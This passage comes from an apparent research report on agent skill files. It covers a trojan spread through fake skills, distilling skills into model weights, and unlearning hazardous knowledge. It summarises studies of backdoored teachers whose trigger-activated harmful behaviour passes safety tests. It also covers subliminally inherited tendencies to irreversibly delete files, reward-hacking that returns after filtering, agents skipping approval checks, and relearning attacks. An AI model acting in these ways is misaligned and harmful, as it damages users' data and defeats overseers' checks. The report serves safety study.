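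A campaign that began in July 2026 shows how far copies can spread. An attacker published fake "improved" versions of popular coding skills that installed a Windows trojan. The original account has since disappeared, but ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that on November 26, Air Security counted 487 public code repositories that still contained the malware. Of these, 413 were forks (copies of another project). One of the malicious skills was still listed on Skills.sh, with three security audits marked as passed.

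Deleting the folder of one of these skills did not remove the trojan, which had copied itself elsewhere on the computer and set up four scheduled tasks to keep itself running. Air Security advised people who had installed one of the skills to wipe the machine, reinstall its software and, from a different device, change every password and key the machine had held.

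## What happens when written skills are trained into the weights?

After developers train a written skill into a model's weights, the model can still use it when the skill file is deleted. Researchers call this internalization, and in several experiments the trained agent did at least as well without the file as it had with it. If a company internalized its payroll-export skill, the agent would still be able to run payroll after the skill's folder was deleted.

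### Why developers do it

A skill file takes up context every time an agent uses it, which adds cost and delay. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained skills into small models and tested them on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find and buy a product matching a description. The smaller model read about 940 tokens per step with skill files in its context and 490 without them.

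Internalization also avoids the problem of agents loading the wrong skill or none. For *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) collected 3.35 million records of real agent work. The agent successfully loaded a skill and then did something afterwards in only 3.2% of them. They argue that general procedures, such as how to debug a program, should be part of the model so that people benefit without calling up a skill.

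Small models may gain the most from having skills trained into their weights, because they often can't use written instructions. In *PR-OPD*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, a skill in its prompt. Its success rate stayed at 0.8% on WebShop and rose only from 23.4% to 25.8% on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks, without any skills, raised its success rate to 55.5% on WebShop and 66.4% on ALFWorld.

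### A teacher with the skill and a student without it

Most of the methods build on context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if some text were still in its context. Witkowski, Detkov and Thomson (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, describe the idea as converting a prompt and a set of weights into new weights. For a skill file, it works like this:

1. The model attempts tasks with the skill file in its context. In this role it is the teacher.
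2. The developer removes the skill from the record of each task. The same model, reading the shorter record, is the student.
3. At each token, the training software compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to every possible next token, and adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer.
4. When training ends, the developer runs the student without the skill file.

The training minimizes

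L(θ) = E[ Σₜ KL( q(· | s, x, hₜ) ‖ p(· | x, hₜ; θ) ) ]

where s is the skill, x is the task, hₜ is everything written before token t, q is the teacher's distribution over the next token, p is the student's, and θ stands for the student's weights. E is the average over tasks and runs.

Suppose the payroll agent has just fetched the month's hours. With the skill file, the teacher assigns a probability of 0.9 to comparing the headcount next and 0.1 to running the script. Without the file, the student assigns 0.3 and 0.7. If we treat this choice as a single token, the KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. If training raises the student's probability of comparing the headcount from 0.3 to 0.8, the divergence falls to about 0.04, and the student usually makes the comparison without the file.

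A version that takes less compute has the teacher write out whole runs and trains the student to predict that text. With enough runs the result should be the same, because the two losses then differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student. But developers have a limited number of runs and usually keep only the successful ones.

Training a student model only to match the token probabilities produced with a skill in context can fail. In Li and colleagues' tests, a skill in context raised a partly trained model's success on WebShop from 42.2% to 56.2%. But when they measured the effect of skills on ALFWorld, fewer than a quarter of the token probabilities changed, so the student had little to learn from. A method that relied only on those probabilities left Qwen2.5-3B at its starting score of 23.4% on ALFWorld. The skills changed the model's internal activations for over 80% of tokens,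 and training the student to match those activations as well as to earn rewards raised its score to 71.1%.

### Taking the skills away during training

SKILL0 combines skills with reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues start training with all the skill files in the model's context and withdraw them in stages. With N files and K stages, the limit in stage k is

N × (K − k) / (K − 1)

so six files and three stages give limits of six, three and zero. Every ten training steps, the software tests the model on matching tasks with and without each file. It drops files that no longer help and keeps the most useful of the rest, up to the limit. A file's usefulness typically rises at first, as the model learns to apply it, and then falls towards zero.

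After this training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B completed 87.9% of ALFWorld tasks without skill files and 86.3% with them. On WebShop it scored 66.4% without them and 64.1% with them, a gap of three tasks out of 128, so the files made no real difference. On ALFWorld, the untrained model scored 17.6%, and a similar method that never used skills reached 78.2%. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from practice on the tasks, and the skills added at most ten points.

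The effect of removing the files depends heavily on the withdrawal schedule. When the full set stayed in context throughout training, removing it afterwards lowered the score by 12 to 13 points. A developer who wants deletion to have some effect could train this way, although the agent would still keep most of the trained ability.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SIRI*, had the model write the skills too. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, first practiced without skills and then summarized its own successful runs as short strategies, each with a description of when to use it. To check a strategy, the software ran the same task several times with it and several times without:

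Δ = average reward with the skill − average reward without it

In the last phase, the student learned only from runs where Δ was positive. It copied the actions in those runs but not the written reasoning around them, and actions that had contributed more to success were given more weight in training.

Before the last phase, the agent succeeded on 80.5% of WebShop tasks with its written skills and 71.9% without them. Afterwards, it succeeded on 81.3% without them, slightly more than it had managed with them before.

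SIRI then discards the collection of skills. Since the model wrote them, this may destroy the only readable account of what it learned. SIRI's test of whether a skill is useful also depends entirely on the reward. If the reward were for finishing payroll by noon, a self-written strategy of ignoring changes in headcount would pass the test and be trained into the weights.

### Training on records of past work

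Reinforcement learning needs an environment in which the agent can practice, and a company can't easily recreate last year's office work, so SkillCore uses old records instead. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 pick out good runs in which the agent had applied a general-purpose skill. The model then removed the call that loaded the skill, the skill's text and any remarks about using it, but kept the agent's later actions. In the 10,037 edited records that passed the checks, the agent follows a procedure without any visible explanation of why.

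The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B on these records. They then tested the models on 348 half-finished tasks, each cut off just before the original agent had loaded a skill, and Opus 4.8 judged how well the models continued. It preferred the trained 8B model to the untrained one in 82.8% of comparisons, and the trained 72B model in 62.4%. Average scores on a five-point scale rose by 54.4% for the 8B model and 16.0% for the 72B model, and more data raised the 72B model's gain to 24.8%. When the researchers trained on the same records without cutting the skills, the win rates were only 58.9% for the 8B model and 35.1% for the 72B model. The tests lasted at most three rounds and replayed recorded tool results, so they don't show whether the models could finish the tasks.

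As a side effect of the training, the models largely stopped opening skill files, including ones they still needed, which matters for safety. On tasks that depended on private information or a particular company's systems, the 72B model called for a skill 65.4% of the time before training and 7.0% afterwards. Mixing in one unedited record for every four edited ones restored the rate to 65.8%, but it reduced the improvement in scores to 7.3% for the 72B model and 42.8% for the 8B model.

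Under *SkillCore*'s distinction, payroll-export is a task-specific skill and should stay in a file. That seems reasonable, since a general debugging routine is less sensitive than a company's approval rules. But the 7.0% figure shows that internalizing the debugging routine could weaken the company's control over payroll. If the agent no longer opens payroll-export, editing the file won't change what the agent does.

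### Citing a file that isn't there

Training a model on runs from which the skill's text has been removed can also teach it to refer to instructions it can't see. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn skills this way. In one example, an agent writes that it needs to create a script "According to the task guidance," and that sentence stays in the training data after the guidance is removed. Meta used this kind of training for safety in Llama 2-Chat, which learned from answers it had written under safety instructions that Meta then removed.

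Between 18.3% and 75.4% of the successful training runs contained a reference to the skill, depending on the model and the task. After full training on these runs, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B cited guidance that was missing in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs. Asking the teacher not to mention the skill made things worse, partly because the teacher began to mention the request.

The researchers' remedy uses a detector that looks for sentences the model would be much less likely to produce without the skill. A skill also makes good plans more likely, so the detector also uses the model's activations to tell a plan from a citation. The developer then rewrites the flagged sentences or leaves them out of the training loss. Leaving them out reduced the false citations by 72.5% to 94.6% without clearly reducing task success. On WebShop, the 4B model's rate fell from 46.0% to 3.4%.

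Liu and colleagues point out that false citations make an agent harder to audit because they misstate the basis for its actions. But if the payroll agent wrote "according to the payroll skill" a month after someone had deleted that skill, the citation would show an auditor that the procedure had survived somewhere. The remedy removes this clue without changing the behavior. In one published example, the corrected models searched the same piece of furniture as the uncorrected one but didn't mention a skill.

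### What deletion does afterwards

These results compare each agent before and after internalization:

| Method and test | With skills, before | Without skills, before | Without skills, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL0, ALFWorld, 3B model | 23.8% | 17.6% | 87.9% |
| SIRI, WebShop, 7B model | 80.5% | 71.9% | 81.3% |
| Context-Grounded Skill Internalization, ALFWorld, 4B model | 67.5% | 39.4% | 85.0% |

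In the last row, deleting the skill file before training would have removed 42% of the agent's successes. After training, the agent did better without the file than it had originally done with it. The developers count this as success, but it also means that deleting the file no longer removes the capability.

A good part of the gain comes from the skill's content. Liu, He and colleagues trained the 4B model on 773 successful runs in which the teacher had no skill, and it reached 54.7% on ALFWorld. When the model was trained on the same number of skill-guided runs, with the skill then removed, it reached 82.5%.

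However, a model can acquire the ability without ever seeing the file. In the same study, plain reinforcement learning with no skills brought the 4B model to 92.0%, higher than either SKILL0 or the researchers' own method. A company that trained its agent on thousands of payroll runs, rewarding it for correct bank files, could therefore put much of payroll-export into the weights without intending to. Before relying on deletion, the company would need to know how the model had been trained as well as where the files were.

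All of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mostly in two simulated environments. It doesn't show how completely a frontier model would absorb a long office procedure with many exceptions. But larger models usually learn more from the same training, so there is little reason to expect deletion to work better on them.

*Parametric Skills* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) takes an intermediate approach by converting each skill into an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Developers can detach an adapter, at least until they merge it with others.

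### What the old file is still good for

A company that trains a written skill into a model's weights should keep the skill file where the agent can't read it, as a record of what the developers intended. If the agent uploads a payment without approval, developers can use the file to confirm that this is a fault rather than intended behavior. They can also use it to identify what to remove if the company later wants the model to unlearn the skill.

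The file is probably most useful as a source of tests, since each rule in payroll-export suggests one. Testers could connect the agent to a fake HR system, set the change in headcount to 1.9% and then 2.1%, and see whether the agent stops only in the second case. Running the agent with and without the file, as Lu and colleagues did during training, would show whether the file still makes a difference.

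These tests are necessary because the trained model may not match the skill file. Training copies what the teacher did, and agents often skip steps in their instructions. Suppose the skill file requires a ledger check, but the teacher skipped it in a third of its runs and the bank files were correct anyway. A filter that keeps successful runs would keep those too, and the student would learn to skip the check about as often.

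Rules that rarely apply are especially easy to lose, because the training runs may never show the agent stopping to ask. The same problem arises when an agent rebuilds a skill from its logs. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) offers indirect evidence from teacher models with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Here the behavior was refusal, and the teachers almost always refused requests containing the trigger. Students trained on the teachers' sampled text picked up broader abilities but little of this behavior, while students trained to match the teachers' probabilities could inherit substantially more of it. A stop-and-ask rule also has a rare trigger, so training on sampled text might pass on the payroll routine without its safeguards.

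The main results for the four methods cover task success, overall quality and false citations. They don't include a rule-by-rule check of a trained model against its skill file. One finding from *SkillCore* suggests that such a check might not make sense for general skills. The 8B model improved about as much on tasks whose skills were missing from its training data, where it won 82.2% of comparisons, as it did overall. It may have learned better working habits that can't be traced to any one skill file.

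Matching gets harder still when the company edits the file. If a manager lowers the headcount threshold to 1%, the agent has one rule in its weights and another in its context. Liu, He and colleagues suggest that a model that remembers rules missing from its context may keep following them when its visible instructions differ. The company should therefore test whether the agent follows the new threshold, and may have to train the model again.

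### Sanitizing the text before training it in

As a possible compromise, developers could let the agent learn in text, sanitize that text and only then train it into the weights. A reader's comment on *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* suggests doing this to avoid processing a long prompt on every run. *What if parameter updates were text* proposes a general version, in which developers optimize a readable "advice string" for a task and then distill it into the model's normal behavior.

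This approach is appealing because a person could read each written skill before the model was trained on it. If the developers saved the text and a copy of the weights at every step, they would have a readable record of what they had tried to teach and could return to an earlier version of the model.

Using written instructions also limits which habits are passed on in training. Suppose a developer uses a cheating model's answers to help write the instructions, cleans the instructions, and gives them to the original model, which then acts as the teacher. Habits that nobody wrote down should not be passed on this way, though they could be if the developer trained directly on the cheating model's answers.

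Distillation makes mistakes permanent, or at least much harder to find. If sanitization leaves a remnant in a prompt, a later reviewer can notice and delete it. After distillation, the same reviewer can only notice the behavior. The training step may also fail, since the advice-string proposal relies on a kind of self-distillation that scored zero on ALFWorld when Liu, He and colleagues tried it with a skill.

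No one seems to have published a test of the whole procedure. A good test would start with an optimized prompt known to cause cheating, sanitize it, distill it into the weights, and measure cheating in both the prompted model and the trained one. Training would then continue on the flawed reward to show how quickly the cheating came back.

### Can unwanted traits get past the cleaning?

Related experiments suggest that the order of the steps matters. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from training data that never mentions it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls. The teacher then writes unrelated text, such as sequences of numbers, and a filter removes anything that hints at owls. The researchers train the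 student, a fresh copy of the same model, on what remains. In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, students trained this way came to prefer owls.

A developer could repeat this setup by accident. Suppose payroll-export contains the line about treating changes in headcount as seasonal. The developer collects a year of runs, notices the line, deletes every mention of it from the records and trains on the rest. As with the owls, the teacher had the unwanted instruction in its context when it generated the runs. Removing the line from the file first and then generating new runs would be safer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models, but in internalization a model usually learns from its own outputs, where transfer is strongest.

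Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested this with agents that use tools. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts when milder actions would do, then had it carry out safe tasks such as listing records. They discarded every run that mentioned deletion or anything like it and trained a student model on the rest. When the student could look into each case before acting, it irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model and 11.2% for a control student whose teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions.

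A language model served as a second filter, checking each run for destructive intent. It removed only one run in 1,200, and the problem remained. Dang and colleagues couldn't determine how the trait was passed on. The filtering itself may have transmitted it, because the choice of which runs to keep can carry information even if every kept run is harmless.

These results apply only indirectly to skill files, because the bias was in the teacher's weights, not in a document. They also varied widely. In a simpler test, where the student had to choose one action immediately, students from three training runs made destructive choices in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of cases. The students mostly obeyed when a task included an explicit ban on deletion, which suggests that a written rule in the prompt still helps after training.

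Removing only some of the bad examples from training data may achieve very little. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes a model trained on 605 examples of cheating mixed with an equal number of harmless ones. It scored 63.5 out of 100 for cheating, compared with 20.9 before training. Removing 151 of the cheating examples and training again left the score essentially unchanged. Adding more model-generated training data could also make a teacher model's hidden traits easier to recover, according to *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026).

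A trait can also come back later. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that distillation on data containing some cheating made models more likely to cheat in later reinforcement learning, including models that had previously resisted cheating. Llama 3.1 8B, however, hardly cheated even after training on such data. A company that trains a slightly contaminated skill into a model might therefore see nothing wrong until the next round of training.

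Ordinary safety tests could miss a deliberate attack on training. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which attackers controlled the teacher model and put trigger phrases in the training prompts. The student model learned to behave harmfully when a prompt contained a trigger, but it became better at refusing harmful requests that had no trigger, so a standard safety test would have shown an improvement.

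Researchers have made some progress on detecting hidden traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find a trait without knowing in advance what it is. The researchers train students on different datasets from the same teacher and compare how the weights change. The task skills differ between datasets, but the hidden trait shifts the weights in the same direction every time. A developer can amplify that direction to see what the trait is, or remove it. So far the researchers have recovered preferences for particular animals. A habit of approving headcount changes without checking them would be a harder test, especially since the developer would want to keep the rest of the payroll skill, which could also show up in every dataset.

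## How well can a capability be removed from the weights?

Developers can make a model fail ordinary tests of specific knowledge while it keeps most of its other abilities, but further training often brings much of the knowledge back. Removal lasts longer when developers prepare for it while they train the model. Most of the evidence is about facts, so it is a weaker guide to procedures such as payroll-export.

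### What unlearning aims for

Ideally, nobody could tell an unlearned model from one that had never seen the target data. Suppose a training procedure A turns a dataset D into weights θ, and a developer wants the model to forget part of the data, D_f, and keep the rest, D_r. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce different weights. Xu and colleagues therefore call an unlearning method U exact if U(θ, D_f) and A(D_r) have the same probability distribution. Giving the same answers to a list of test questions is not enough to meet this standard.

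Retraining from scratch on D_r meets this standard, but takes about as much compute as training the original model. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reviewed the main families of methods that need less compute and found none that matches a retrained model.

The definition is also framed in terms of data, but a company usually wants to remove an ability. Nobody can list every document that helped a model learn to run payroll. Even a model retrained without any payroll records might be able to run payroll, because it would still have learned to program and to read spreadsheets.

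In practice, most methods look for weights that make this sum small:

J(θ) = λ₁ × L_forget(θ) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ) + γ × Ω(θ, θ₀)

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the target, and the retain loss falls as it gets better at everything the developer wants to keep. The optional last term penalizes weights that are far from their original values, θ₀. The coefficients λ₁, λ₂ and γ set the balance between the terms. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a low forget loss but a very high retain loss.

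### Making the target text less likely

The simplest forget loss uses gradient ascent to lower the probability that the model gives to the text in D_f, whereas ordinary training would raise it. This method has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that it keeps changing the weights after the model has lost the text, until general performance collapses and the model writes gibberish.

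Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), works like this:

1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model.
2. For each text in D_f, the software calculates r, the probability that the current model gives the text divided by the probability that the frozen copy gives it. At the start, r is 1.
3. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of (2/β) × log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive setting.
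4. The developer usually adds an ordinary training loss on text the model should keep.

Because of the logarithm in its loss, NPO makes smaller updates against a text as the text becomes less likely. It multiplies the gradient ascent update, whose weight stays at 1, by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the text's current probability divided by its probability at the start. If β is 1, this factor is 1 at the start and about 0.02 once the text has become a hundred times less likely.

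Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Earlier methods struggled to make a model forget 10% of the biographies without severely degrading the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO), combined with a retain loss, gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget half of them.

### Scrambling what the model computes

A second approach ignores the model's output and changes its activations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) together with a set of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, RMU has two parts. It pushes the activations for the target text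 towards a random vector, and it holds the activations for other text close to those of the original model. The loss is

L = E_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α × E_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

where h(t) is the activation for token t at a chosen layer, h₀(t) is the original model's activation for the same token, u is a random direction picked once at the start, c sets how far to push, and α sets the weight on keeping everything else intact. After training, a question about a dangerous virus produces activations close to c·u at that layer, and so does a question about a different virus. The later layers then have little to work with.

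Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, ran both methods on Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion parameters. RMU lowered its accuracy on the biology questions, WMDP-Bio, from 83.2% to 44.1% and left its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU at 82.4%. NPO did much worse here than on the invented biographies. It lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy only to 76.4% and reduced the MMLU score by five points.

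Scores in the forties are hard to interpret, though. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP-Bio right. A model that scores in the forties could therefore know almost nothing about the subject or quite a lot.

### The knowledge comes back

In 2024, several groups showed that such results could be very shallow. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned RMU-treated models on just ten examples unrelated to the hazardous knowledge, which restored most of it. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

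If an attacker trains a model on the subject it was meant to forget, it is harder to tell whether the model is recovering old knowledge or learning it again. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that separates the two. They divided the facts to be forgotten into two groups with as little overlap as possible and applied unlearning to both. They then trained the model on the first group, as an attacker would, and tested it on the second. For example, they might train the model on the dates of some twentieth-century events and ask for the dates of others. One date doesn't reveal another, so any improvement has to come from knowledge that the model kept. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports recovery rates above 88% in this test.

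Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along the others. Unlearning mostly changes the activations along the few dominant directions, which many texts share. Training on one group of facts pushes those shared directions back, and the other facts return with them. They estimate that relearning reverses roughly this share of the change along a given direction:

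1 − exp(−k × σ² × T)

Here σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and k is a constant. An attack that reverses 95% of the change along a dominant direction would reverse about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the forget loss, so that more of the change falls in the remaining directions, where an attacker will find it hard to undo. An earlier method by Sondej and Yang, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR, 2025), instead filters the dominant directions out of each weight update. Xiao and colleagues tested both with Llama-3.1-8B, using Deeb and Roger's procedure. Some runs used RMU and others used MLP Breaking, which changes the output of the layers thought to store facts until it no longer resembles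 the original.

| Method | Cybersecurity, after unlearning | After relearning | Biology, after unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU, CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

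The last row shows a large improvement. After the attack, the model did only slightly better than guessing, and its MMLU score stayed within a point of the original 65.1%. RMU alone had lowered that score by 12 points or more. The improvement seems to come mostly from the combination, because adding MCU to plain RMU lowered the relearned cybersecurity score only from 54.6% to 53.9%. Another 2025 method, which looks for weights that can be changed slightly with little effect on performance, gave small and inconsistent gains.

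These results cover one kind of attack. Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether clever prompts can bring the knowledge back, or whether storing the weights at lower precision can, as people often do to run a model on cheaper hardware. The settings also matter. When they removed only two dominant directions instead of four or more, the biology score after relearning rose to 36.7%, although the score before the attack looked excellent, so a developer who tested only the unlearned model would have picked a bad setting.

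No method can prevent relearning altogether, because even the ideal model, which never saw the data, could learn the subject from a textbook. Researchers can fairly test an unlearned model by training another model without the data and checking whether the unlearned one picks up the subject faster.

### Keeping the knowledge out in the first place

O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, filtering the training data in two stages. A program searched each document for terms that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 papers on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, were kept without further checks. A small classifier then determined which of the rest to drop. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and dropped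 every document with two or more terms, which removed 8.4% of the main training data.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on biology questions when they had to answer without seeing the options. Even after up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, they still had much less of that knowledge than the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The researchers tested one such safeguard, circuit breaking, and it quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models.

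That much resistance would not stop a well-equipped attacker, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than the computing power, because the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to assemble and contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

The main drawback of filtering is that it has to happen before training. A developer who finds a dangerous ability in a finished model, or later decides that biologists need the filtered material, would have to train the model again. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it gets while running. When the researchers put a paper's abstract in the context, the filtered models answered questions about it well, and an agent can often find such material itself, as *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026)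 describes. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness could be useful when a company runs the model on its own servers. The company could keep the sensitive biology outside the weights, in a database that it connects only for trusted users.

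### Giving the knowledge its own place

Filtering depends on accurate labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A looser filter would discard less of the useful text but let through more hazardous documents, which the model would learn from normally.

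Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, lets the model train on everything but reserves a small set of parameters for the unwanted subject. In the main experiment, the subject was biology and the training data was English Wikipedia. The researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each block of the network, and treated three kinds of text differently:

- **Articles labeled as biology.** The model used all its parameters to read them, but training changed only the reserved ones.
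- **A tenth of the other articles.** The software switched the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the network had to learn to manage without them.
- **Everything else.** Training proceeded as usual.

At the end, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero, which removed much of the model's biology.

This works even if many biology articles have the wrong label. Once the reserved parameters start to specialize, unlabeled biology text mostly changes those parameters too. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% as much. Less Spanish knowledge leaked into the remaining parameters as model size increased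 from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

On Wikipedia, Selective Gradient Masking removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at any given level of general performance. To test how well the removal lasted, the researchers retrained each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost the subject. This took 50 steps with RMU and 350 with either Selective Gradient Masking or the stricter of two filters. Selective Gradient Masking needed about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

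The Wikipedia model had only 254 million parameters, tiny by current standards and too small for tests like WMDP to be very informative. Shilov and colleagues could measure how badly it predicted biology text, but not whether it could still help someone with a biology task. The method also can't be used on an existing model, because the reserved parameters have to be in place from the start.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

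Jin and colleagues try to fix that last problem. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which parts of each layer consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5 has 256 experts in each layer and normally uses eight at a time. The researchers' method, called REX, adds new experts, moves the hazardous knowledge into them, and then takes them out:

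1. The software counts how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text. In each layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference, and weakens the originals.
2. Training continues on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts. For general text, the software hides the new experts, so the old ones learn to do without them and gradually lose the hazardous knowledge they held. Extra losses teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts.
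3. The developer removes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to clean up what is left.
4. If the model needs more training, the developer puts the new experts back, trains the whole model and removes them again before release.

Jin and colleagues tested this on three models, including Qwen3.5 (35 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (26 billion). The further training in the table used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, excluding life-science material.

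| Accuracy on WMDP-Bio | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts removed, then cleaned up with RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, after further training with the new experts attached | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| The same, after further training without them | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
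| Ordinary RMU, after further training | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

Removing the experts does less than the method's name suggests. In all three models, more than half of the accuracy above guessing remained until the RMU cleanup. But the choice of experts did matter, since removing the same number of random experts from Intern-S2 barely changed its score.

The best results after further training depend on who does the training. The fourth row describes a developer who still has the new experts and can use them to absorb whatever the training brings back. Somebody who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so the fifth row applies to them. On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, further training returned the score to almost exactly its level before the cleanup, which suggests that it undid the RMU step and left the rest of the removal in place. Even so, the public versions still scored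 well below the models treated with RMU alone. The results don't show how well the removal would survive training directly on hazardous biology, which O'Brien and colleagues tested on their own models.

The method also reduces general ability more than RMU does. The biology versions of the three models lost between 4.0 and 5.6 points on MMLU before the further training. More than half of that loss came from ten biology and health subjects that make up 15% of the test, so it might matter more to a hospital than to a bank. Removing cybersecurity knowledge lowered MMLU scores by at most 2.4 points, although Gemma 4 also lost 18 points on a test of school mathematics.

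### What this has in common with deleting a file

Selective Gradient Masking and removable experts make a model's weights partly separable, as files are. Developers can remove one block of numbers without changing the others. With REX they can also put the block back, which raised Qwen3.5's score from 32.4% to 80.8%. A laboratory could give the complete model to vetted researchers and release the version without the block to the public, much as a company could install payroll-export only on the finance department's computers.

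An expert resembles an externalized skill only in that it can be removed. Nobody can open an expert and change a 2% threshold to 1%, or read it to find out what else will be lost with it. The developer also has to choose the subject in advance and collect a large body of text about it. That is feasible for virology, where the text already exists in thousands of papers, but it would be a poor fit for one company's payroll rules.

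### Can a model unlearn a procedure?

Nearly everything above tests whether a model can answer questions or predict text about a subject. The closest counterpart to removing an agent's skill is ToolDelete, from Cheng and Amiri's *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2025), which is designed for models trained to call particular tools. It needs a copy of the model from before that training. For each request that involves an unwanted tool, it trains the current model to give the earlier copy's answer instead of calling the tool. It also trains on examples of the tools the model should keep.

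Before unlearning, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 75.7% of the tasks for the tools it was supposed to forget. Afterwards it succeeded on 30.5% with one version of the method and 28.7% with another. A model retrained without those tools succeeded on 38.5%.

The last figure is the most interesting one for skills. A model that had never trained on the tools could still do half as well with them as one that had, presumably because it had learned to use similar tools. Even perfect unlearning would leave that much ability behind. ToolDelete made the model worse with the tools than one that had never trained on them. A company worried about misuse might welcome this, but it doesn't fit the definition of exact unlearning, and the model may have learned to avoid the tools without forgetting how they work. Trying to restore the ability with further training would help settle this, but Cheng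 and Amiri didn't do so.

Calling a tool is also much simpler than running payroll. Unlearning could remove the approval rule but leave the upload step, as an incomplete cleanup of logs could. An average success rate wouldn't reveal this, because the agent would fail many tasks and appear to have lost the skill.

Some parts of a procedure may also be much harder to remove than others. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text, unlike filtering out biology, hasn't reliably made models harder to misuse. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a few documents, but not for broad tendencies that a model can pick up almost anywhere. By that reasoning, a developer might be able to remove an unusual bank format from the weights, because it appears in few places. A habit of continuing after a failed check would be harder to remove, because a model could learn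 it from almost any task with a deadline.

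## When is deleting a file better than unlearning, and when is it worse?

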